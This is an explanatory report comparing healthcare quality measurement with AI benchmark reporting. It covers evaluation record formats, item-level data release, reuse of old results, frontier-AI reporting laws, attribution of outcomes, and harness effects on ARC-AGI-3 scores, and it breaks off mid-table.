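- **Tier 1.** The concept is clear, an international method exists, and countries regularly produce the data. In every region where the indicator is relevant, this must be true of at least half the countries and cover at least half the population.
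- **Tier 2.** The concept is clear and an international method exists, but countries do not regularly produce the data.

An earlier version of the classification had a third tier for indicators without an established method. *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (International Association of Universities) explains that all the indicators are equally important and that the tiers only help in planning their implementation. The expert group updates the tiers after reviewing data availability each year (UN, 2026), so an indicator can move up without a change to its definition.

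Oregon favours measures that already have data, while the UN expects governments to collect whatever data are missing. The UN's approach is better for deciding what matters, because it keeps important indicators even when nobody has collected the figures. However, an official indicator may then have no figures for much of the world. Even for indicators in the UN's first tier, up to half the countries in a region may not regularly produce them. A programme that has to pay hospitals this year can't wait for better data, but it could still keep a list of the measures it would use if the data existed.

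### Recording an AI result so that others can use it

AI developers and researchers have plenty of benchmark results to reuse, but they store them in incompatible ways. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format and a public database for these results. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, which had arrived in 31 formats and covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

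Each record describes one run of a test and has up to five parts:

- **Source.** This part shows who ran the test and whether they also developed the model. It also distinguishes a result from the contributor's own run from one copied out of a paper or ranking.
- **Model.** The record gives the model's name and how the tester reached it, because the same model can give different answers through different providers.
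- **Settings.** These include the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words, and the maximum length of an answer. If a setting is unknown, the record shows that it is missing and does not assume a default.
- **Result.** Besides the score, there is room for the range of possible scores, the uncertainty and whether a high score is good. A score of 0.31 might be good on a test of offensive language, where lower is better, but poor on a programming test.
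- **Individual items.** This part is optional. It can hold every prompt, answer and score, along with a log of any tools the model used.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, shows why these details matter. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B scored 5.47 on a standard text with one program and 8.79 with another. The total prediction error was the same, but one program averaged it over tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) and the other over whole words. Because lower perplexity is better, someone comparing only the two scores might think the model had become worse.

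When two accepted results conflict, the database keeps both. Testers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, because they used different harnesses. Contributors can't alter an old record, but they can retract it or add a correction. This is sensible because another programme may already have relied on the original figure.

Explaining a discrepancy between two scores sometimes requires the individual answers. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the rerun selected different examples because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the official records for one model contained blank answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real ones. Someone with only the two headline scores might have attributed the difference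 to the model.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing all the results in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is probably only a few dollars for each of the 200,000 results. This is a conservative estimate of running costs and leaves out the most expensive work, such as tests in which models carry out long tasks with tools, repeated runs and human marking. Including such work could raise the total by orders of magnitude. Reusing results therefore saves very little money for multiple-choice tests but may save a great deal for long tests with tools. The saving in any particular case is hard to estimate because developers rarely publish what their evaluations cost.

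### What published results leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. The tool shows who reported a score, what is missing and whether other reports agree. It gives no grades, and readers can choose between a technical view and a plain-language summary.

Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They counted each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule separately, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test. For most tests, they required only the temperature and maximum answer length, not hardware details. For tests in which models act with tools, they also required the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits, but the plan and limits were always missing.

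Developers' own reports were the least complete. On 180 model-benchmark pairs with published results from both the developer and an outsider, developers had filled in none of the basic settings and outsiders had filled in 16.6% of them. Some of the missing settings may be in technical reports that the database failed to capture, although Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting. Anyone who wanted to reuse a result would have to check the source.

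Buyers will also usually have no second score to check a published one against, because for 98.2% of the pairs only one party had reported a score. In 181 cases, several organisations had published results for the same model using the same scoring rule, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5%. These cases may not be typical, and some of the differences may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold does not account for.

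### The case for releasing individual answers

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish the items, the models' answers and the score for each answer, wherever law and ethics allow. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to more than 160,000 items.

Existing benchmark results can help identify faulty items. On a sound item, models that do well on the rest of the benchmark should succeed more often than models that do badly. The correlation between success on an item and performance on the rest of the benchmark was 0.84 for one item in MMLU, but near zero or negative for others, which some of the stronger models got wrong more often than weaker ones. A low correlation is a reason to recheck an item's wording and official answer, though it does not prove that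 the item is faulty.

The answers can also show that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. bAbI Task 15, a test of simple deduction, gives facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. If the test measured only deduction, the choice of animal for the right answer should make little difference. But when researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the correct answers. All the items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with "wolf" into another. The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, which an overall percentage would not have revealed.

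One objection to publishing these data is that it makes more work. According to the paper, nobody has to run the model again, because a tester has already produced the answers. But somebody has to convert, check and upload them, and keep maintaining the shared archive. Still, most benchmark answers contain nothing private, so they are much easier to publish than patients' records, which hospitals can't simply release.

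### When an old result can replace a new test

A programme that already has a result for a model should not automatically ask for another test. But the old result is a full substitute only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The model is the same version, with the same safeguards, and users reach it in a way that does not change its answers.
2. The harness is the same, including the tools and memory available to the model.
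3. The prompts and settings are the same.
4. The tester made as much effort to draw out the model's ability as the new programme requires, including the number of attempts and the time and money allowed.
5. The items and scoring rule are the same, and nobody has since found serious faults in them.

The new programme must also address the same question as the old one. Suppose a developer tests a model in March on 200 faulty computer programs, giving it one attempt to repair each and recording every attempt. The model repairs 80, or 40%. If a customer asks in June how often the model succeeds at the first attempt with the same harness and settings, the developer can reuse the March result because nothing has changed.

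The developer also has a safety policy that requires extra precautions if the model can repair at least half of the programs within ten attempts. The 40% score is not enough to determine whether it can. If the model always repairs the same 80 programs and never the others, it will still repair 40% within ten attempts. But if it has a 40% chance of repairing any program on each attempt, it will repair about 99%.

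The developer can still reuse part of the March test. A program that the model repaired on its first attempt also counts as repaired within ten attempts, as long as the repair was genuine. So the developer only needs to retest the other 120 programs, giving the model up to nine more attempts at each. This takes at most 1,080 new attempts, compared with 2,000 for a full test. The developer can stop as soon as the model has repaired another 20 programs.

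If the developer had since built a better harness, the old successes would still show what the model could do, but the old failures might be due to the old harness. So old results are more useful for showing that a model has reached a safety threshold than for showing that it has not. If the developer had retrained the model in May, neither the successes nor the failures would be reliable, because the new version might have lost some abilities and gained others.

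The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes some allowance for new models that are close to old ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it normally have to use independent outside evaluators. An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that they may be exempt if they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. To do this, they must show that the two models have comparable benchmark scores and are similar in other ways, such as their architecture. Usually only the company that made both models has this information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers also need not publish summaries of their safety documents for models that qualify as "similarly safe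 or safer".

This exemption spares a developer the cost of an outside evaluation, but the developer can't rely on old results alone and still has to run benchmarks on the new model to show that it resembles the old one. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the relevant part of the Code, also expects that developers will often need the most advanced methods, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by simpler ones.

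The exemption is reasonable if the benchmarks are relevant to the danger in question. Two models could have the same scores in mathematics and programming while one was much more willing to help with a weapon. Developers should also compare each new version with the model that outsiders tested. If they compared it only with the previous version, small changes could add up to a large one that nobody had evaluated.

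### Published tests and training data

Reusing a test is riskier in AI than in health. A hospital that reads the definition of the blood-clot measure may change how often it scans patients, but next year it will be measured on different patients. Most AI benchmarks test every model on the same items, and publishing those items makes contamination of the kind OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified more likely. The risk grows as more people copy and discuss them.

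The paper on releasing item-level data argues that openness can also help prevent contamination. A developer can't remove test items from its training data if it doesn't know what they are. Published answers also give outsiders some evidence for checking a developer's claim that it removed them. This argument is persuasive where developers want clean results. But publication also makes cheating easier for developers who don't, and the answers can leak solutions. The benefit therefore depends largely on whether outsiders would catch the cheating.

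Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. FutureHouse could compare the answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published research because it had access to the questions. If the steward had kept them all private, developers might have continued to quote scores without knowing how many of the official answers were in doubt.

The paper suggests three safeguards between full release and secrecy. One is to keep some items private. Suppose a steward divides 400 items at random, publishes 200 and keeps the rest private. If a model then scores 90% on the public items and 75% on the private ones, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 3.7 points. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the random division makes a difference in difficulty an unlikely explanation too, so the steward would have good reason to suspect contamination. But testing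 a company's model often means sending the private items to that company's computers, so the steward also needs an agreement that the company will not keep them.

The steward could instead give the data only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. This suits questions about dangerous subjects, although it gives the steward considerable power over who may criticise the benchmark. Third, the steward could publish everything after a fixed delay. Researchers could then find faulty items and study how models had changed, but the data would probably arrive too late for someone choosing between current models.

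The paper concludes that the benefits of openness outweigh the risk of contamination if there are safeguards like these. That is convincing for benchmarks that developers no longer rely on, since contamination can do little further harm to them. For a benchmark in current use, it would be better to publish a random sample of the items with the models' answers and let independent auditors see the rest. Detailed questions about making weapons should stay private even after developers stop using those questions.

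## One report for several programmes

Even when a result is good enough to reuse, the hospital or developer that produced it may have to report it several times, to different bodies and in different forms. Programmes can reduce this work in three ways, which people often confuse:

- **Alignment** is the use of the same measures by different programmes. If one insurer asks doctors about blood pressure and another asks about cholesterol, they are not aligned.
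- **Harmonisation** makes the specifications of similar measures agree, so that people can compare the results.
- **Mutual recognition** means that each programme accepts a report made for another, even if its own rules would have been slightly different.

### Two reports on the same patients

A small difference between specifications can require a second report. GAO's *Health Care Quality* (2016), a study by the US Congress's audit office, compares two measures of blood pressure control. The first covers patients aged 18 to 75, and the second those aged 18 to 85. They also treat diagnoses such as diabetes differently and sometimes use different thresholds. The first requires a reading below 140/90 for patients with diabetes, while the second accepts a reading below 150/90 for people aged 60 to 85 without it.

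In a simplified, invented example, Insurer A counts patients aged 18 to 75 and requires a reading below 140/90. Insurer B counts patients aged 18 to 85 and relaxes the threshold to 150/90 for those aged 60 and over. A clinic has 1,000 patients with high blood pressure.

| Age | Patients | Below 140/90 | Below 150/90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–59 | 400 | 280 | 320 |
| 60–75 | 400 | 240 | 320 |
| 76–85 | 200 | 100 | 150 |

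The clinic reports that 520 of 800 patients (65%) met insurer A's target and 750 of 1,000 (75%) met insurer B's. Nobody can work out one percentage from the other. If the clinic kept the actual readings, a computer could calculate both. But if staff recorded only whether each patient met insurer A's target, they would have to check 360 charts again to get insurer B's figure, covering the 160 patients aged 60 to 75 who missed insurer A's target and all 200 patients over 75.

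The insurers could harmonise their measures by agreeing on one age range and one threshold, or insurer B could recognise the report for insurer A. Insurer B would then learn nothing about patients over 75, and the clinic would look worse than clinics that used insurer B's easier threshold. Recognition therefore works best when the differences are too small to affect any decision, or when the programme does not need to compare the results with others.

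Even a fully harmonised measure may need two reports. SHADAC's *Aligning Quality Measures across Payers* notes that insurers using the same measure may still have different reporting requirements, such as the period the data must cover. The National Quality Forum similarly found that differences in the wider measurement process create significant work for providers, even apart from differences in the measures.

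### How much duplication there is

*The Significant Lack of Alignment Across State and Regional Health Measure Sets* (Bazinsky and Bailit, 2013) contains the best-known count of measures. Bazinsky and Bailit, working for a coalition of employers and union health funds, collected 48 sets of measures from 25 states and three regional collaboratives. The sets contained 1,367 measures, or 509 after removing repeats. Only 20% of the measures appeared in more than one programme. Breast cancer screening was the most common, in 63% of the programmes, and only 19 measures appeared in at least a third of them.

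The 20% figure makes the duplication look somewhat worse than it was. It must refer to the 509 distinct measures, so about 407 measures each appeared in only one programme and about 102 were shared. Those 102 could account for as many as 960 of the 1,367 places in the sets, or 70%. The true share is probably lower, because some sets included several versions of one measure, but a doctor would still have come across shared measures much more often than 20% suggests.

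But programmes that shared a measure did not always use it in the same form. In 83% of the sets, at least one measure had been modified, and two programmes had modified every measure they used. Bazinsky and Bailit found modifications in 23% of the standard measures they could identify. The real figure is likely to be higher, because they counted a measure as unmodified if they could not see its specification.

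Programmes also wrote 198 measures of their own. About 35% of these seemed to fill a gap, for example in measuring cost or care coordination, and 41% were about running a particular programme. Another 14% appeared to duplicate standard measures for no obvious reason. Bazinsky and Bailit suggest that the programmes may not have known about the standard versions.

This was a convenience sample that left out hospital measures and the sets insurers had written for themselves. It shows that duplication was widespread in 2013 but can't give a reliable national rate. GAO looked for better evidence three years later and concluded that nobody knew the full extent of the problem.

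The usual figure for the cost comes from *US Physician Practices Spend More Than $15.4 Billion Annually*, a survey by Casalino, Gans and colleagues published in 2016. Of the 1,000 randomly chosen medical practices invited, 394 responded. Practices spent 15.1 hours a week per doctor dealing with outside quality measures, including 2.6 hours of the doctor's own time. This came to about $40,000 per doctor per year, or $15.4 billion a year for general internists, family doctors, cardiologists and orthopaedic surgeons across the country.

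The 15.1 hours a week cover all the work on quality measures, although they are often attributed to misalignment. Most of that time, 12.5 hours, went on entering information into patients' records solely for the measures. If every insurer asked for the same information, a practice would still have to enter it once. The time spent keeping track of specifications, 0.7 hours a week, depends more directly on how many versions there are. Misalignment does matter to practices, since 46% in the survey called measures that were "similar but not identical" a significant burden.

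The estimates are also rough. One person in each practice had to guess how long everyone else spent on each task, and practices that disliked the measures may have been more willing to reply. But the total excludes computers, office space and all other specialties.

GAO identified three causes of misalignment from interviews with officials and experts. Each payer chooses its measures independently, clinics keep their data in different systems, and there are few measures that everyone thinks are likely to improve care. A common list directly addresses only the first. An insurer that agrees to the list may still change a measure because its clinics cannot supply the data in the standard form.

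### Core sets and their uptake

The Core Quality Measures Collaborative released its first seven core sets in 2016. A commentator quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Have CMS, AHIP cured quality measure fatigue?* welcomed them as a major simplification but "only a start".

According to CQMC's *Principles for Core Set Measure Selection* (2021), a core set should contain as few measures as possible, require the least work and emphasise outcomes. It should also be useful to patients, doctors and payers, and give a complete picture of whether care is safe, effective, timely and fair. Each measure should be scientifically sound and tested at the level at which programmes will use it, such as individual doctors or whole clinics. The collaborative's sets exclude cost measures because payment schemes already address cost.

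These principles conflict, since a complete picture of care usually needs more measures. The collaborative acknowledges that some of the principles are aspirational. In its 2025 update, it added measures of complications, disease control and avoidable use of care, and looked for ways to fill gaps in patient experience and coordination. CMS reports that seven work groups reviewed 173 measures over the year. About ten years after it was founded, the collaborative also drafted a guide to putting the core sets into practice.

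Programmes have not always used the core sets they agreed on. Avalere Health's *Identifying Payer and Provider Opportunities for Quality Measures Alignment* examined the 90 measures then in the core sets. In 2019, 56 of them (62%) were in the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, Medicare's main payment scheme for individual clinicians, and 19 (21%) were in no CMS programme, although CMS had helped to found the collaborative. Some of the measures may not have suited Medicare patients, and the figures are now seven years old.

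Massachusetts has more recent and more encouraging figures. The state's health data agency, CHIA, surveys insurers about contracts that give providers an overall budget for their patients' care. Adherence to the state's list of approved measures rose from 65% in 2019 to 92% in 2026, largely because insurers used fewer measures from outside the list. On average, insurers also adopted 87% of the measures in a smaller core set, up from 74% a year earlier, although individual insurers ranged from 50% to 100%.

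The second figure is the better test of sharing, because an insurer could use only two measures, both from the approved list, and still have neither in common with another insurer. These figures reflect voluntary use, but a new law makes adopting a measure set mandatory from the 2027 contract year. It would be worth checking whether the insurer at 50% catches up then, since voluntary agreement seems to have worked well for most of the others.

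States have tried several kinds of mandate. *Aligning Quality Measures across Payers* (Planalp, 2019) compared five states that had received federal money for payment reform. Connecticut and Washington relied mainly on persuasion. Rhode Island required commercial insurers to use the state's measures in any contract that included quality measures. Minnesota prohibited insurers from requiring measures outside its list, though they could still use no quality measures at all. Minnesota's approach limits the number of reports more directly, while Rhode Island's does more to make results comparable.

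### Medicare's Universal Foundation

In Medicare, CMS has less need for persuasion because it chooses the measures for its own programmes. CMS's *The Universal Foundation* lists nine entries for adults, including breast cancer screening, control of high blood pressure and screening for depression. To qualify, a measure should have a high national impact, apply to several populations and settings, and be scientifically acceptable and feasible. It should also have "no unintended consequences", which is unrealistic for any measure that affects payment.

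In 2024 CMS added separate sets for hospitals, maternity care and care after a hospital stay, so a programme can combine the common measures with others suited to its patients. When CMS chooses measures for a new programme, it now looks first at those already in its other programmes, according to its *2025 MUC List Overview*.

The Foundation does not have a single measure for every subject. It has four for readmissions. The adult list offers a choice between one for health plans and one for hospitals, the hospital set has the hybrid version of the hospital-wide measure, and the set for later care has a measure of potentially preventable readmissions. Some of the differences are reasonable, because a health plan and a nursing facility look after different groups of patients, but a hospital cannot assume that one report will cover all four measures.

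CMS has made part of this system compulsory. Since 2025, accountable care organisations in one of Medicare's largest schemes have had to report a set of measures called APP Plus, as CMS explains in its regulatory filing. These organisations are groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care. Solis (2025), in *Medicare alternative payment program updates for 2026*, reports that CMS was adding colorectal cancer screening, which is in the Foundation. It removed a measure of screening for social problems that affect health, which was in the Foundation's first version but has since been dropped. A common core can therefore change from year to year, and everyone who reports it has to adjust.

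A larger problem is that CMS controls only its own programmes. Doctors interviewed in the Texas Medical Association's *Quality Measures Transformation Catches Medicine’s Attention* approved of the Foundation's aims, but one pointed out that Medicare and Medicaid cover only a fraction of many practices' patients. Other insurers still use different measures for the rest.

### Accepting another country's laboratory tests

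Chemical regulators have gone further than health insurers towards mutual recognition. Under a 1981 decision by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, members accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. National inspectors check the laboratories, and the countries evaluate one another's inspection schemes. A manufacturer can therefore test a pesticide for toxicity in one country and submit the same study in another.

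The regulators have to accept the data but can draw their own conclusions. One country might allow the pesticide while another bans it, perhaps because farmers there would use it near drinking water. The blood pressure example could work the same way if the clinic sent both insurers its patients' ages and readings and let each apply its own threshold.

AI regulators could accept one another's evaluation results on similar terms, but they lack most of what makes the chemical system work. They have neither agreed test guidelines nor inspectors to check that evaluators follow them. A regulator that accepted a developer's score today would be relying on the developer's honesty and its choice of harness and settings.

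### What frontier AI developers have to report

Companies that build the most advanced models, often called frontier developers, face a growing number of reporting regimes. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them and report serious incidents. To document how it meets these duties, a company that signs the Code of Practice sends the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, a framework describing how it manages risk. It also sends a report on each model, normally before releasing the model in the EU. The public receives at most a summary, and only where publication would help people assess or reduce systemic risks.

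California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and, when they release a new model, a transparency report. In the report, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, usually every three months.

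New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, its publication duties resemble California's. Unlike California's law, it gives an office in the state's Department of Financial Services a supervisory role and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

Other regimes are voluntary. The OECD hosts a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord covers how companies supervise themselves more than how they report results to a regulator, and nobody can enforce it in court.

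Suppose a developer tests a new model before release with its safeguards switched off, and the model completes 30% of a set of simulated cyber-attacks. The table shows where the developer would probably have to report that one result.

| Regime | Where the result belongs | Main reader | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The model report, with enough detail to support the assessment of risk | AI Office | Normally before release in the EU |
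| SB 53, for release | The summary of catastrophic risk in the transparency report | The public | At or before release |
| SB 53, for internal use | The summary of risks from internal use, if the company uses the model itself | California's Office of Emergency Services | Usually every three months |
| RAISE Act | A published report similar to California's | The public | At or before release, from 2027 |
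| Hiroshima framework | No fixed place, though the company could cite it as an example of its testing | The public | When the company next reports on its practices |

An auditor appointed under the White House accord might also examine the result. The score is the same for every reader, but the developer has to explain it differently to each. The AI Office needs to know how the developer ran the test and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public mainly needs to know whether the released model, with its safeguards on, is dangerous.

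Incident reports are harder to combine. The regimes define incidents differently, so a developer cannot work out from one report what another should contain. If thieves steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), a company that has signed the EU's Code has five days to send an initial report. SB 53 generally allows 15 days, but treats the theft itself as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A theft that hurt nobody might therefore require a report under the Code but not under SB 53. New York allows 72 hours for the incidents its law covers.

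SB 53 gives limited recognition to compliance with other rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules on incident reporting that are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow those rules, and does so, also satisfies the state's requirement. This clause covers only incidents and only federal rules, so it would not let a developer substitute a report made for the EU or New York. The Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models does not extend to American filings either.

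Developers can still save some work without formal recognition. SB 53 lets them include the required information in a larger document, such as the model card they already publish. A careful developer could write one model card that meets the requirements of both California and New York, then use it as the basis for its European report.

### Objections, and a common core with supplements

The most serious objection to a single report is that one mistake would reach everyone who uses it. Breast cancer screening, the most widely shared measure in the 48 sets, had lost its NQF endorsement by 2013 because medical guidelines had changed, but 30 sets still included it. The Universal Foundation also depends heavily on one steward, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA). According to NCQA's *Fired Up for The Universal Foundation* (2023), 17 of the 24 measures first proposed came from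 NCQA.

Disagreement between separate reports can reveal an error, but only if different people collected or checked the data. Five regulators that receive five versions of a developer's own score have no more independent evidence than one regulator has. They would do better to share one report and spend part of the savings on having an outsider repeat a sample of the tests.

Readers also need different details. Many of the orthopaedic surgeons who commented in Casalino and colleagues' survey thought most quality measures suited family doctors but not their own specialty. Bazinsky and Bailit wanted much more alignment but did not recommend identical measures for a commercial insurer and a programme providing long-term support to people on both Medicare and Medicaid. A common format also cannot establish whether a score is valid for each reader's purpose.

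Some findings also have to stay confidential. If the 30% score came from attacks on widely used software, publishing the successful methods would help real attackers. SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

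These objections rule out sending everyone an identical document, but the different versions can still share most of their contents. The states Planalp studied typically divided their lists into "core" measures, which they wanted everyone to use, and a "menu" of optional ones. The Universal Foundation's extra sets for hospitals and maternity care follow the same principle.

For the cyber-attack result, the common core could be a machine-readable record, like those in the Every Eval Ever database, that each authority could load into its own system. The AI Office could receive a supplement with the full logs and the developer's assessment of the risk, and the published report could explain the result in ordinary language. Details of successful attacks could go in a restricted annex for the officials who need them.

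The supplements could grow until they become separate reports again. If each of five authorities adds 40 questions to a core of 20, a developer has 220 questions to answer, only 80 fewer than with five separate reports. Authorities could limit this by checking whether another authority already asks a question before adding it, and by publishing a reason for each one they add. They should also leave the wording of the core unchanged, since small local changes made so many of the shared health measures hard to compare.

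A shared core also needs a version number and a record of who received it. If the developer later finds that a fault in the harness made some attacks fail, it can send one correction to every authority that relied on the 30% figure.

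## Responsibility for the result and for the measure

The party that should get the credit or blame for a result, such as a hospital's readmission rate or a model's score, is usually not the one that looks after the shared measure by paying for its upkeep, correcting its errors and handling complaints. Hospitals are responsible for their Medicare readmissions, for example, while CMS, as steward, is responsible for how it counts them. A developer can send one correction to every authority only if somebody has the job of finding the mistake.

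### Several parties and one patient

Attribution is the rule that assigns a result to the person, organisation or component held responsible for it. Assigning a result is easy when a patient sees only one doctor. But within a month, someone with heart failure may see a hospital team, a cardiologist, a family doctor and nursing home staff, any of whom could prevent a relapse or contribute to one. Shared accountability holds several parties jointly responsible for a result that none of them controls alone.

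The Measure Applications Partnership's *Coordination Strategy for Clinician Performance Measurement* (2011) recommended sets of measures that promote shared accountability. The Partnership's members wanted providers to talk to one another and patients to move smoothly between them, and they thought measuring each setting separately kept providers apart. When they reviewed the measures Medicare proposed for adjusting doctors' pay, they found none on team-based care and few for specialists, and they warned that these gaps could hinder shared accountability.

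An individual doctor can't tell what to change from a result for a whole health system. The partnership therefore also wanted "cascading" measures, harmonised measures applied at every level from the system down to the clinician. In its example, a system tracks how many of its patients smoke, while each clinician tracks the share of smokers referred to local stop-smoking services.

The system is measured on its smoking rate and each clinician on referrals. Using different measures is sensible, because a clinician controls referrals much more than smoking, and may have too few patients who smoke for a meaningful rate. But the cascade works only if referrals help people to stop smoking. If they don't, every clinician could score well while the system's smoking rate stayed the same.

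The Institute of Medicine's *Vital Signs* (2015) extends shared accountability beyond health care. It points out that access to care for people with diabetes depends on communities finding those at risk, as well as on waiting times and insurance. This is a fair description of what affects health, but it spreads responsibility across many parties. If a county's diabetes figures get worse, the figures alone won't show whether clinics, insurers or local government should have acted.

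### Who answers for a readmission?

Readmission is a hard case because it happens after the patient has left the hospital. A patient may come back because a surgeon made a mistake, nobody arranged a follow-up appointment, or the medicine was too expensive. Under Medicare's original measure, the hospital is responsible. According to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3495*, the version for clinicians assigns each admission to up to three groups of clinicians, so one readmission can count in three groups' rates.

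Going further and rating individual doctors would probably not work. *Variation in Length of Stay and Outcomes among Hospitalized Patients* found that hospitalists, who specialise in treating hospital inpatients, differed consistently in how long they kept patients and where they discharged them to, but hardly at all in how many of their patients died or were readmitted within 30 days. When doctors' true rates are nearly the same, a ranking of them mostly reflects chance. Doctors could still influence readmissions, since they may all be doing about equally well.

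Hospitals also complain that they are penalised for readmissions unrelated to the original illness. *What is the impact of a clinically related readmission measure* tested how much this matters, using Medicare claims from Michigan for 2011 to 2013. Counting only related readmissions reduced the average rate from 12.5% to 11.3% for pneumonia and from 5.8% to 4.9% for joint replacement. But the hospitals' ranks hardly changed, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.95 between the two methods. A hospital close to a penalty threshold might still care which method Medicare used.

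The choice of which patients to assign to a provider can matter much more. *Analysis of North Carolina Medicaid Claims Data* simulated an accountable care organisation for children under two rules. Prospective attribution assigns patients in advance, based on earlier care, while retrospective attribution assigns them afterwards, based on where they went during the year. The organisation had 27,290 children at an average monthly cost of $279 each under the prospective rule, and 40,093 at $214 under the retrospective rule. If an insurer had set a target of $250, the organisation would have missed it under the prospective rule and met it under the retrospective one.

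This is a simulation of one organisation's costs, so it does not show how often attribution rules change the ranking of hospitals or doctors. The National Quality Forum's *Attribution* (2016) also reports evidence that changing the rules can alter results. Researchers working for the Forum's expert committee found more than 170 attribution models, either used by payers or proposed, but little rigorous evaluation of them. The committee concluded that it had too little evidence to recommend any particular model.

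A generous assignment rule gives each provider more patients, which makes its score more reliable, but some of those patients will have received little of their care from that provider. A strict rule avoids this problem but leaves more patients with no responsible provider. *Unattributed Medicare beneficiaries have greater social disadvantage* applied the rules of a Medicare primary care scheme to 39 million people and could not assign 3.4 million. The unassigned patients were more likely to have low incomes, and 22% were non-White, compared with 15% of those assigned. A programme that judged providers only on assigned patients would miss a group that may need particular attention.

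HCP-LAN's *Accelerating and Aligning Population-Based Payment Models* (2016), from a network working on payment reform, recommends first asking patients who their doctor is. This seems fairer than inferring it from bills. Asking won't help with people who have no regular doctor, so a programme should also report how many patients it could not assign.

### Does joint responsibility let everyone off?

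Under shared accountability, each party can blame the others. Sharing may also make prevention unprofitable. Suppose a hospital could call all its patients after discharge for $30,000 a year, and the calls would avoid $60,000 in readmission penalties. If the hospital pays the penalties alone, the calls are worth making. If it splits the penalties equally with a family practice and a nursing home, it saves only $20,000, which is less than the calls cost.

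This is a good argument against dividing a penalty, but groups can share responsibility without dividing the penalty. Medicare's clinician measure counts the whole readmission in each responsible group's rate, so preventing a readmission improves a group's rate as much as it would if that group alone were responsible. The disadvantage is that three groups may call the same patient, and each may suffer for another's mistake.

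Cascading measures can make it harder to shift blame. The hospital could report how quickly it sends discharge notes, and the family practice how soon it sees the patient, alongside their joint readmission rate. If the notes arrive on time but the practice never offers an appointment, it is fairly clear that the practice failed. The joint rate is still necessary because both could meet their own targets while ignoring a patient who can't afford the prescribed medicine.

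Medicare also uses a simpler approach that makes one party responsible for everything. Its measure of spending per patient covers the period from three days before a hospital admission to 30 days after discharge, and counts the cost of care elsewhere during that time against the hospital. This gives the hospital good reason to work with efficient nursing homes, but it also holds the hospital responsible for decisions it did not make. NQF's committee recommended assigning results only to those who can influence them. It also noted that providers often had no way to appeal if a payer assigned them the wrong patients.

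### Model, harness or deployer

A benchmark score depends on the model and its harness. In ordinary use, results also depend on the deployer, the organisation that puts the model into use and decides what instructions and tools to give it. Under the NQF committee's principle, the model's developer would be responsible for what the model can do, the harness's builder for the harness's memory and tools, and the deployer for the choice of system and the work it is given. But a single score doesn't show how much each contributed. To find out, a tester has to change one part and keep the rest the same.

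ARC Prize, a non-profit that writes benchmarks, did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean that the model completed 60% of the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

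OpenAI had already objected to the benchmark's harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness let a model see its earlier moves and short notes but discarded its private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with "compaction", which summarises a long conversation. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

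On the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the model's developer designed, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort.

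| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost, rounded | Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
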